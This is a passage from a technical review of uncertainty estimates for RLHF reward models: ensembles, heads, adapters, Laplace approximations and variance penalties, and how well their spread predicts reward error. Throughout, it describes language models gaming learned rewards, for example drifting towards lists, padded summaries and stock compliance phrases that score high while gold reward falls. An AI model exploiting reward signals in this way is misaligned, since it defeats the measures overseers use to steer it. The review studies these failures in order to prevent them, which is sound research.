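| Method | HelpSteer: MSE | HelpSteer: $R^2$ | UltraFeedback: MSE | UltraFeedback: $R^2$ | PKU-SafeRLHF: MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF: $R^2$ |
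|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, random half | 0.611 | 0.357 | 1.481 | 0.563 | 0.173 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.949 | 0.607 | 0.073 | 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.395 | 0.473 | 0.632 | 0.110 | 0.881 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.543 | 0.383 | 0.794 | 0.013 | 0.985 |

Dropout and the ensemble both beat the baseline on all three data sets, which suggests that their spread helps identify reliable predictions. The ensemble had a higher $R^2$ than dropout on each data set, but dropout had a lower squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF.

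On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's squared error is 68% below the baseline's, but its $R^2$ is only slightly higher. Since $R^2=1-\mathrm{MSE}/\mathrm{Var}$, the variance of the ratings must be about 3.4 in the random halves and 1.3 in the half that the ensemble selected. The ensemble therefore kept responses with more similar ratings, which are easier to predict with a small squared error. The unexplained share of the variance fell only from 44% to 37%.

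Some of this improvement may also come from better predictions rather than from the spread. An ensemble averages several networks, so it can have a lower error than the baseline even on a random half. Comparing each method's error on its selected half with its error on all responses would separate the two effects, but Pan and colleagues don't report this.

UARM's lead is weak evidence against ensembles as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Pan and colleagues designed UARM to capture how much ratings vary for a given response, including the randomness of the raters. The test measures error against the observed ratings, so a method scores better if it avoids responses with noisy ratings, even if the reward model predicts their average rating accurately. The spread of an ensemble without a noise estimate isn't meant to include the raters' randomness.

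Pan and colleagues, like Gleave and Irving, found that the spread contains some information about error. The ranking of methods also changed with the data, as it did in *RewardUQ*. None of the three papers shows that a spread of a given size corresponds to an error of that size, which would be the clearest sign that an ensemble or dropout resembles a posterior.

### Away from the training data

Once a language model starts to optimize a reward model's score, it produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tests uncertainty estimates under these conditions. The researchers used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels. During reinforcement learning against the smaller model,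 they saved responses every ten steps and compared the estimated uncertainty with the gap between the two rewards.

An uncertainty estimate based on the smaller model's last-layer features, similar in form to the Laplace formula, generally rose as the gap grew. The researchers also tested an ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, so that their combined size roughly matched that of the 7-billion-parameter model. On summaries of Reddit posts, the ensemble's spread did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five members. The researchers suggest that the 3-billion-parameter models had learned the preferences less well, so the test partly compares model sizes.

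The test is also easier than predicting the error of individual responses. As training continues, the responses move further from the reward model's data and the gap between the rewards grows. Any quantity that increases steadily during training will correlate with the gap, even if it doesn't predict which of two responses from the same step has the larger error. One could check whether spread does better than this by comparing responses within each step, or by using the distance from the starting policy as a baseline.

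How well disagreement predicts error can depend strongly on the data, as an experiment on world models shows. These models predict future states instead of rewards. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error for five networks with different seeds. The correlation was 0.678 in situations produced by a policy for the task, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random behaviour. In a further test, it weakened as the starting situation departed from the training data, and also as the later actions did.

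If the same is true of rewards learned from demonstrations, the spread could predict error well near the expert's behaviour but fail in states that a new policy visits. Researchers can test this without human labels by choosing a reward, simulating an expert who follows it, training an ensemble on the resulting demonstrations, and comparing the ensemble's spread with its error. They should measure the error in differences between returns, because shaping can change individual rewards without changing behaviour. The test trajectories should come from policies trained on the learned reward as well as from the expert. Researchers can't predict the outcome from the results for language models, because training on demonstrations adds noise from an inner planner and leaves a different set of rewards undetermined.

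## Experiments on shared features and loss of diversity

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble's spread predicted error poorly because every member started as a copy of one pretrained language model. Later experiments varied what the members shared. In some ensembles the members differed only in a final linear layer, while in others they came from different developers and were pretrained separately.

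### Differences that the backbone discards

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) write the reward from head $i$ of an ensemble with one backbone as

$$r_i(x)=\mathcal H_i\big(\mathcal F(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the backbone and $\mathcal H_i$ is the head. If two inputs have the same features, every head gives them the same reward, whatever its weights. More heads, random priors on the heads or resampled data don't change this. Dropout on the last layer has the same limitation if one mask applies to both inputs. So does a last-layer Laplace approximation, whose standard deviation for a reward difference is zero when the feature difference $\Delta z$ is zero.

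Two different texts rarely have identical features, but they can have very similar ones. Suppose two summaries of an article differ only in a date, and one date is wrong. Under the Laplace approximation, the standard deviation of their reward difference is at most $\lVert\Delta z\rVert/\sqrt\lambda$. If the backbone shrinks the feature difference $\Delta z$ to a hundredth of its former size, this bound shrinks by the same factor. The method then predicts nearly equal rewards with little uncertainty, even though a reward that depends on correct dates may fit the training comparisons just as well.

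Better features reduce the problem, which may be one reason the head-based methods in *RewardUQ* did much better on a backbone already trained on millions of preference pairs.

### How much error the spread misses

Members with different features can still make the same mistakes. Let $e_m$ be member $m$'s error in a reward difference. Suppose that, over many test pairs, each member's error has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. For a positive $\rho$, we can write $e_m=c+u_m$, where the shared part $c$ has variance $\rho s^2$ and each member's own part $u_m$ has variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. The shared part cancels when we subtract one member's reward from another's, but stays in the average. With $K$ members,

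$$\mathbb E[\text{ensemble variance}]=s^2(1-\rho),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right),$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the ensemble's average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive equivalent formulas, but divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$ when they compute the disagreement. The table shows the resulting standard deviations for $s=1$.

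| Correlation $\rho$ | Reported spread | Error of the average, 5 members | Error of the average, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.9, the standard deviation across five members is 0.32, but the actual error of their average is 0.96. Adding 95 members leaves this gap almost unchanged. Averaging $K$ members with correlation $\rho$ reduces error only as much as averaging $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent members, which is about 1.1 for these five.

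Even samples from an exact posterior have correlated errors. Suppose the true reward difference and the $K$ members are independent draws from one posterior with variance $v$. Each error is the difference of two draws, so its variance is $2v$. Any two errors contain the same true value, so their covariance is $v$ and their correlation $\rho$ is one half. The ensemble variance is then $v$ and the error variance of the average is $v(1+1/K)$, so the two are nearly equal when $K$ is large. In a large ensemble, the ensemble variance is therefore too small when $\rho$ is above one half and too large when $\rho$ is below it.

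Shared error also matters more when an optimizer searches for high rewards. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab give a bound of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\ln n}$ on how much the ensemble's average reward overrates the selected response, apart from any constant for the prompt. Here $\bar e$ is the average of the members' errors. With $n=64$ and five members whose errors each have variance 1, the bound is 1.3 if the errors are uncorrelated and 2.8 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the correlated ensemble has the smaller spread.

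Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect shared error from the members' scores alone. In their proof, they add any function $h$ of the response to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error. This leaves every score unchanged, so the scores are compatible with both the original true quality and the altered one.

Measuring $\rho$ therefore requires an outside standard, and noise in that standard biases the result. If a gold reward model has independent error with variance $\tau^2$, that error appears in the measured error of every member. With $s^2=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\tau^2=1$, the measured correlation is $1.5/2=0.75$, so a well-calibrated ensemble would seem to have too much shared error. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by measuring the errors against two standards whose own errors are independent, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge,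 and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the gold model makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, it hides the shared error and the measured correlation is too low.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

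The reward models for two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, were trained on human comparisons. For the third task, writing factual summaries of news articles, they were trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

The 25 models for a task were about equally accurate on held-out data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on summaries that one of them had selected. The next table shows how the largest models scored summaries that one model had picked as the best of 64. A random summary had an average reward of 0.67.

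| Model that scores the chosen summary | Average reward | Would make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 | 100% |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 2.63 | 43% |
| Different pretraining seed | 2.35 | 26% |

These averages give a rough estimate of how similar the models are. Suppose two models' scores for summaries of the same post are jointly normal with equal variance and correlation $r$. When the first model chooses the summary it scores highest, the second model's average gain over a random summary is then $r$ times the first's. The gain is 2.21 for the model that chooses, 1.96 for models with the same pretraining and 1.68 for models with different pretraining, so $r$ is about 0.89 with the same pretraining and 0.76 with different pretraining. Choosing the best of two summaries instead of 64 gives almost the same estimates, 0.90 and 0.76, so the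 assumption seems reasonable here.

The variance between members is proportional to $1-r$. An ensemble of different pretraining seeds should therefore have about 1.5 times the standard deviation of an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion, but Eisenstein and colleagues don't test whether the larger spread is a better guide to error.

The experiments show that the reward models disagreed more when the responses changed. As a language model was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, the rank correlation between reward models fell, especially when they had different pretraining seeds.

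One experiment tested whether ensembles choose better responses. For each post, it averaged the rewards of five models over 64 summaries and picked the one with the highest average. The win rate is the share of posts for which a larger reward model scored this summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward used for the choice | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
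| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may miss the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a judge that had not been trained on those comparisons, the language model PaLM 2. Pretraining ensembles again did significantly better on Reddit summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly on the assistant task. Single models did worse than ensembles on both tasks.

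The win rates in the table are based only on the average reward, so they don't measure whether the ensembles' standard deviation is the right size. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average lowered the best result from 90.0% to 89.5%. Pretraining ensembles probably do better because their errors are less correlated, which improves the average.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for cases in which even different pretraining seeds didn't help. They trained language models by reinforcement learning against the 770-million-parameter reward models, both one at a time and as a pretraining ensemble, and found several changes in the output that the ensemble failed to prevent:

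- On the assistant task, answers increasingly took the form of lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, but roughly half of the answers after training against the ensemble or any of three of its members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long under the ensemble, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
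- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, with every member and with the ensemble.

The list example is the clearest evidence of misplaced agreement. Since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, the data give no evidence that people generally prefer them. A posterior with a separate effect for list format should put that effect near zero, or leave it uncertain for questions that rarely had list answers, rather than assign high probability to more lists being better. The reward models may have learned to reward something that often goes with lists, such as an appearance of completeness, and then extrapolated this to answers unlike any in the data.

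Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failure similarly. Ensembles can give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but training moves the language model's output far from that boundary, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout. Their five pretraining runs still had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and human comparisons, and any of these could have caused the shared mistakes.

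### Ten heads that differ in their starting weights

The ten reward models that gave such different scores to the answer about Superman had almost everything in common. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model, based on the language model Gemma-2B-it, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze its backbone, added nine new linear heads next to the existing one, and trained all ten heads for another half pass through the data.

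The median variance in reward across the heads was above 3 on each of four groups of benchmark responses. To check that the heads didn't differ only by a constant, the researchers measured the variance of the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and it was also substantial. They conclude that the disagreement reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise".

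The loss is the sum of the ten heads' losses, so all heads train on the same batches in the same order. The backbone is also frozen, so the nine new heads can differ only because they started from different random weights. As the earlier theory showed, linear heads on a frozen backbone would all reach the same solution under weight decay if training converged.

These heads probably stopped far short of that point. The optimizer, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate or less in each step. Over 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that starts at 0.00001 and falls to zero, a weight can move by about 0.01 in total. If the heads start from the default distribution in the PyTorch library, a starting weight has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the training is too short to reliably remove the random start. Weight decay shrinks the weights by only about one part in 100,000 over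 the whole run.

This is the clearest evidence of optimization noise in these experiments. The check on reward differences rules out constant offsets between heads as the cause of the spread, but it doesn't rule out noise, since ten untrained heads would also disagree about which response is better. Some of the remaining spread may still reflect real ambiguity, because random starting weights can act as samples from a prior. One could separate the two by training the heads longer on the same data, since any spread that disappears was due to stopping early.

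Fine-tuning seeds raise a weaker form of the same concern. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, models with the same pretraining learned from the same comparisons, so their disagreement also comes from randomness in training. Pretraining seeds are random too, but they change the features a model uses to generalize, so models that differ in them are more likely to learn different rewards that fit the data.

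### Why larger networks may disagree less

The spread can also shrink without any new data. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studies ensembles in which each member is itself an ensemble that averages the predictions of $M$ networks. As $M$ grows, all members approach the same average, so the disagreement between them goes to zero.

Averaging several networks within each ensemble member reduces the reported uncertainty much more than the actual error. In an ensemble of five networks with $s=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the formula for correlated errors implies that replacing each network with an average of 16 such networks cuts the variance of each member's own error from 0.5 to 0.03 but leaves the shared variance at 0.5. The reported standard deviation drops from 0.71 to 0.18, but the error of the overall average only drops from 0.77 to 0.71.

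Kirsch confirmed the effect by grouping 24 image classifiers into sub-ensembles of different sizes. The classifiers had learned to recognize animals and vehicles, and Kirsch tested them on photographs of house numbers. Larger sub-ensembles disagreed less with one another about these photographs, and their disagreement was slightly less useful for distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

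Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network also averages over many internal predictors, so that ensembles of large networks behave like ensembles of ensembles. In experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while accuracy stayed stable. The uncertainty gap between digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing also shrank, but disagreement separated the two groups slightly better. Disagreement can therefore still rank inputs correctly as it shrinks, even though its size becomes less meaningful.

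Kirsch supports this with the theoretical claim that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function regardless of their random initialization. This conflicts with the formula He and colleagues use for wide networks, in which each network keeps its own random initial function far from the data. Kirsch's claim holds only if that initial function is zero or vanishes as the network gets wider.

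Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models don't show the predicted trend either. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases at the smallest size, 55% at the middle size and 43% at the largest, so the larger models disagreed more. These models differ in more than width, and none of Kirsch's experiments uses reward models. His results are good evidence that the size of the spread can depend on the network when the data stay fixed, but weak evidence about the spread in large reward models.

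### Heads, adapters and full copies

The main reason to share a backbone is to reduce the number of parameters. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a full ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models needs about 21 billion parameters, while three heads on one backbone add only a few thousand to the backbone's 7 billion. LoRA adapters are a compromise, since each member gets its own small change to the backbone as well as its own head.

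Ahmed and colleagues compared three heads on one backbone with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained a language model against the lowest of the three rewards and scored the result with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Both ensembles reduced overoptimization, in which the gold reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, and they reached similar gold rewards over three seeds.

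This doesn't show that the heads capture as much uncertainty as separate models. All the reward models started from the same fine-tuned language model, so the separate ones may have been almost as alike as the heads. Each separate model also trained on the data three times, while the model with three heads trained on it once.

Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of full copies, heads and adapters. When each reward model picked the best of 50 to 200 responses and GPT-4 judged the picks, full copies and adapters did better than heads, and every type of ensemble did better than a single reward model. Language models trained with reinforcement learning scored 4.35 ± 0.12 with adapters and 4.20 ± 0.10 with heads on a benchmark of two-turn conversations, so the difference could be due to chance. Using the average reward alone worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation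 from it, so, as with the pretraining seeds, the benefit of these ensembles doesn't depend on an accurate spread.

The adapters in Zhang and colleagues' ensemble have more in common than the design suggests. Training adapters on the original language model didn't work well, so the team first fine-tuned the whole backbone, with several heads attached, on one set of preferences. They then added the adapters and trained them on a second set. Every member therefore started without anything the backbone had lost in the first stage.

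Initialization also limits the diversity of adapter ensembles. As Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, the matrix $A$ in an adapter's product $BA$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. The product is therefore zero in every member, so all members begin with identical features. Unlike full networks with different random starts, they can develop different features only during training.

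The first training step shows where this variety comes from. Suppose a training example gives the layer an input $u$. With ordinary gradient descent, the step changes the layer's output for another input $v$ by an amount proportional to $(Au)\cdot(Av)$. Let the entries of $A$ have variance $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter, and let $u$ and $v$ have length 1. The product averages 1 if $v=u$. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt r$ across members, which is 0.35 for rank 8 and 0.13 for rank 64. At least in this first step, the members' disagreement about an unrelated input depends on the rank, which engineers choose mainly to save memory.

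| Design | What the members have in common | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one backbone | All features | The final layer |
| Adapters | Pretrained weights and initial features | Small changes to the features, and the final layer |
| Fine-tuning seeds | Pretrained weights | All weights after fine-tuning |
| Pretraining seeds | Architecture, source of text, preference data | Features learned from the start |
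| Different model families | Often the preference data and much of the pretraining text | Architecture, pretraining and features |

### Models from different families

Using models from different developers costs less than pretraining several models from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests such an ensemble, with four language models as judges: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward for each solution to a maths problem was the average log-probability that the judges gave to the answer "Yes" when evaluating it. Accuracy on the benchmark GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

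Using judges from four separate families therefore didn't prevent reward hacking. But the experiment doesn't show that all four judges made the same mistake, because a single judge's score can raise the average. One of the judges was also the model in training, so its judgements could change along with its solutions. A plot of each judge's score would show whether the spread between them grew as accuracy fell. If it did, monitoring the spread would have given a warning that the average didn't.

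Afrin and Shihab audited ensembles drawn from five models in three families, using a model from a fourth family as the outside standard. They report finding limits to disagreement as a diagnostic when the search for high scores intensified. They also cite recent work by Kim and colleagues documenting correlated failures across large model families.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It treats ensemble members as random draws from a distribution of training runs and derives how fast their average converges. It also proves that a language model aligned to a reward close to the gold reward will do well on the gold reward. But averaging more runs only brings the ensemble closer to the average of all possible runs, which equals the gold reward only if the runs have no shared error. Averaging can therefore help and still allow the failures that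 Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Making members disagree

If ensemble members are too similar, one can train them to differ. Zhai and colleagues found that adapters with different random initializations gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards diversity. They stack the $A$ matrices of all members vertically and increase the ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values). The ratio is highest when all rows are perpendicular and equally long.

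Random adapters already come close to this maximum. Five adapters of rank 8 in a layer with 4,096 inputs give a stack of 40 random rows. These are almost perpendicular because the space has so many dimensions, so the ratio starts within about 0.1% of its maximum. The extra term can keep the adapters from becoming more alike during training, but it can hardly make them more diverse than they were at the start. Different matrices don't guarantee different rewards either, because the reward also depends on $B$ and the rest of the network.

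Their loss also applies the Bradley-Terry model to the average reward of all members, so individual members don't have to fit the comparisons. If one member overrates a response by 3 and another underrates it by 3, the loss is the same as if both were right. Samples from a posterior, by contrast, must each be plausible given the data.

The vase example, with weights $w_1$ for the centre and $w_2$ for the cup, shows how much this matters. Suppose a person gives ten ratings of 1 to vases in the centre with no cup below. We train two members with squared error and weight decay, and subtract from the loss twice the distance between their values for each weight. This diversity training is simpler than Zhai and colleagues' because it acts directly on the rewards.

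| | Standard deviation of $w_1$ | Standard deviation of $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.30 | 1 |
| Diversity bonus, each member fits the ratings | 0.09 | 1 |
| Diversity bonus, only the average fits the ratings | 1 | 1 |

When each member has to fit the ratings, the bonus puts most of the disagreement on $w_2$, which the ratings do not constrain. This is an advantage over weight decay alone, which would leave no spread. But the spread of $w_1$ is less than a third of what it should be, and the spread of $w_2$ is right only because the bonus has a suitable strength. Doubling the bonus would double both spreads. When only the average has to fit, the members disagree about $w_1$ as much as about $w_2$, and they would still do so after ten thousand ratings.

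Diversity training can also produce disagreement that has no effect on behaviour. Language reward models can differ most easily in the arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a bonus for different rewards would push these constants apart first. A bonus for disagreeing about the difference in reward between two responses could simply change the members' scales. If the members share a frozen backbone, no bonus on the heads can make them disagree about a detail that the features leave out.

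To set the strength of the bonus, one needs to know how much the members should disagree. Zhai and colleagues evaluate their reward models with the expected calibration error, which gives little information about the spread of the members' scores. It would be better to collect new human labels on responses from the language model being trained, and choose the strength at which the spread matches the size of the errors on those responses. Some outside information of this kind is necessary because one can't detect shared errors from the members' scores alone.

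### Other remedies

Kirsch proposes splitting a large network into smaller sub-models and measuring how much they disagree. This recovered some of the lost uncertainty in image classifiers, but the amount depends on how one divides the network.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent how far a response is from the preference data. That could help with the list-formatted answers, which all ensemble members scored highly even though they made up half of the answers, far more than is normal in the data. But these methods have to measure distance in some set of features. If the features come from the reward model's own backbone, two summaries that differ only in a date will still look the same, so features from a separately trained model would be safer.

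For the same amount of compute, separately pretrained backbones seem a better choice than more heads or more fine-tuning seeds, because ensembles of them consistently did better on Reddit summaries. Using publicly available models from several developers avoids repeating the pretraining. But such models also differ in quality, so a weak model's mistakes would increase the spread even where the data are clear.

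### Shared assumptions in learning from demonstrations

Reward networks trained on demonstrations often have no pretrained backbone, so they avoid one source of similarity, but they can still receive the same limited inputs. In Triest and colleagues' off-road experiment, all 16 networks used the same 12 features for each cell of the map. If a hay bale and a boulder match on all 12, and their surroundings match too, each network gives both objects the same cost. Training with new random seeds can't correct this, but adding colour images to the laser scans might.

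The members also share a model of the expert. If every member's planner stops early, as in the earlier example where all learned twice the true reward difference, the errors have a correlation of 1 and the spread is zero. The same can happen if all members assume that the expert is more reliable than they are, or if the expert has a consistent bad habit. An ensemble whose members use different planners or values of the confidence constant $c$ would reveal some of these errors.

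The simulated test suggested in the previous section could also measure the correlation, and its outside standard would have no error. One could train several ensembles on the same simulated demonstrations, varying only the random seeds in one, the input features in another and the planner in a third, and calculate $\rho$ for each. A correlation near one half would be a good sign. If it is 0.9 for different seeds and much lower for different features, an ensemble that varies only the seeds would greatly understate the uncertainty about the reward.

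## Evidence from using the spread to select, train and query

Several groups have used the spread of a learned reward to improve a language model's results. Some lower the score of responses whose reward is uncertain, and others use the uncertainty to choose which responses people compare. Better results may mean that the spread was informative, but they may also come from averaging several reward models or from making the language model more cautious, and neither requires the spread to resemble that of a posterior.

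### Averaging, caution and information

Averaging the scores of several reward models can improve selection even without using their spread. Suppose the true reward varies between responses with variance 1, and each of five reward models adds an error of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' errors. One model's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, and the average of the five has a correlation of 0.79. If the true rewards and errors are normally distributed, best-of-n selection with the average gains 12% more true reward than selection with one model.

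A penalty can also make selection more cautious without containing any information about errors. Suppose each member of an ensemble multiplies the same reward $R$ by its own positive factor, so all members rank responses identically. If the factors have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the variance across members is $0.25R^2$. Subtracting half of this variance from the mean leaves $R-0.125R^2$, which peaks at $R=4$ and then falls.

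Yang and colleagues asked a heavily trained language model for a company that gives back to its community, and it repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, quality and integrity. The response had a learned reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9. The penalty above would lower its score to 0.8, less than an ordinary response with a learned reward of 1. The penalty would prevent overoptimization here even though the members agree on which response is better.

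If the aim is a high expected reward, an exact posterior wouldn't need a penalty, because the posterior mean of a response is its expected true reward. A penalty helps when the scores are more like noisy measurements. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 across responses. Response A has a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, and response B has a score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.3. The expected true reward is the score divided by one plus the error variance, which is 1.5 for A and 1.8 for B. Selecting the higher score picks A even though B has the higher expected reward, and a penalty on the variance can correct this. So if a penalty raises the average gold reward, the spread may well contain information about error, but the ensemble's mean probably isn't a posterior mean.

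### Penalties on a reward ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of an ensemble:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2 .$$

The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as the gold reward. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on these labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters per model. The members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer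 and the order of the data.

In best-of-n selection, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models selected among these responses by the mean, the worst case or a variance penalty. All three methods ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels had no noise, and up to about 75% higher when they did. With noisy labels, selection by the mean showed overoptimization, but the other two methods did not.

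Coste and colleagues also measured how often each method's final response had a higher gold reward than the response from a single reward model. These are the win rates with 25% label noise.

| Optimizer and size of each reward model | Mean of five | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
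| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

A method no better than a single model would win 50% of the time, so the mean accounts for most of the improvement in best-of-n selection, including 7.8 of the 8.2 points for the 44-million-parameter models. The penalty matters much more in reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning can move the language model towards responses that it would almost never have produced before, whereas best-of-n only chooses among responses from the original model.

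Reinforcement learning usually also includes a divergence penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the log-ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original one. Coste and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this noticeably reduced the gold reward. With the worst case or the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough and reduced the gold reward by almost nothing. At every weight they tried, both methods did at least as well as the average single model.

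This is evidence that the spread penalty does more than add general caution, because a divergence penalty also adds caution and did worse by itself. But the spread penalty also benefited from averaging, and the spread may simply increase with a response's score, as in the example with different scales. On noisy labels, the ensemble mean did best with a divergence weight of 0.1, ten times the best weight for the penalized rewards, so the spread penalty seems to replace part of the divergence penalty.

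Coste and colleagues report that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ work well. Engineers therefore need to do little tuning, but the experiment hardly tests whether the spread is the right size. The same was true of the tuned exploration bonuses described earlier.

They also tracked the variance between members during reinforcement learning with noisy labels. It rose about 2.5-fold when the language model maximized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. They interpret this as a hint that the penalty stops the language model from exploiting individual members that overestimate the reward. However, an optimizer penalized for variance will reduce it whether or not the variance is related to error, so the higher gold reward is the more relevant result.

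Later experiments with larger reward models support the conclusion about best-of-n. Subtracting the standard deviation slightly lowered the win rate of Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensemble, and Zhang and colleagues' ensembles did about as well with the average alone (see the previous section).

### Laplace penalties with the same average reward

A Laplace approximation adds a variance to one trained reward model and leaves its predicted reward unchanged. Comparing selection with and without the penalty therefore removes averaging as an explanation. Yang and colleagues made this comparison with a 70-million-parameter reward model, applying the Laplace approximation to its LoRA adapter. The gold reward and the size of the language model were the same as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 12,500 responses and selected by one of two scores,

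$$\hat R(x)-\kappa\sqrt{\Lambda(x)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat R(x)-\kappa\,\Lambda(x),$$

where $\hat R(x)$ is the trained model's reward for response $x$, $\Lambda(x)$ is its Laplace variance and $\kappa$ sets the strength.

Without a penalty, the gold reward rose with $n$ at first and fell when $n$ became large. Both penalties gave considerably higher gold rewards. Their results were similar, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller $n$.

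Yang and colleagues also trained an ensemble of such models. Its plain average did much better than one model, and subtracting a penalty based on the members' Laplace variances improved it further. This penalty doesn't use the disagreement between members, so the result supports the Laplace variance but isn't evidence about the ensemble's spread. Yang and colleagues also claim in their conclusion the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n selection.

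The penalty grew with $n$, which Yang and colleagues take as a promising sign that the approximation detects unfamiliar responses. But selected responses also have higher learned rewards as $n$ grows, so a penalty that depends only on the learned reward could grow too. With a linear head, for example, doubling a response's features doubles its reward and quadruples its variance. The Laplace variance of an adapter may also tend to increase with the size of the reward, in which case part of the benefit would come from avoiding extreme scores.

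Using a smaller $n$ is an even simpler form of caution in best-of-n. If selection without a penalty reaches its highest gold reward at 1,000 responses, a fair test compares that peak with the highest gold reward reached with the penalty at any $n$, because anyone can stop at 1,000. A penalty that only prevents the decline at larger $n$ doesn't produce better responses than stopping at the peak, though it is useful to people who don't know when to stop.

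### Uncertainty from last-layer features

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* computes uncertainty from the last-layer features $z$ of a single reward model:

$$U(x)=b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i\big(z_i^+z_i^{+\top}+z_i^-z_i^{-\top}\big).$$

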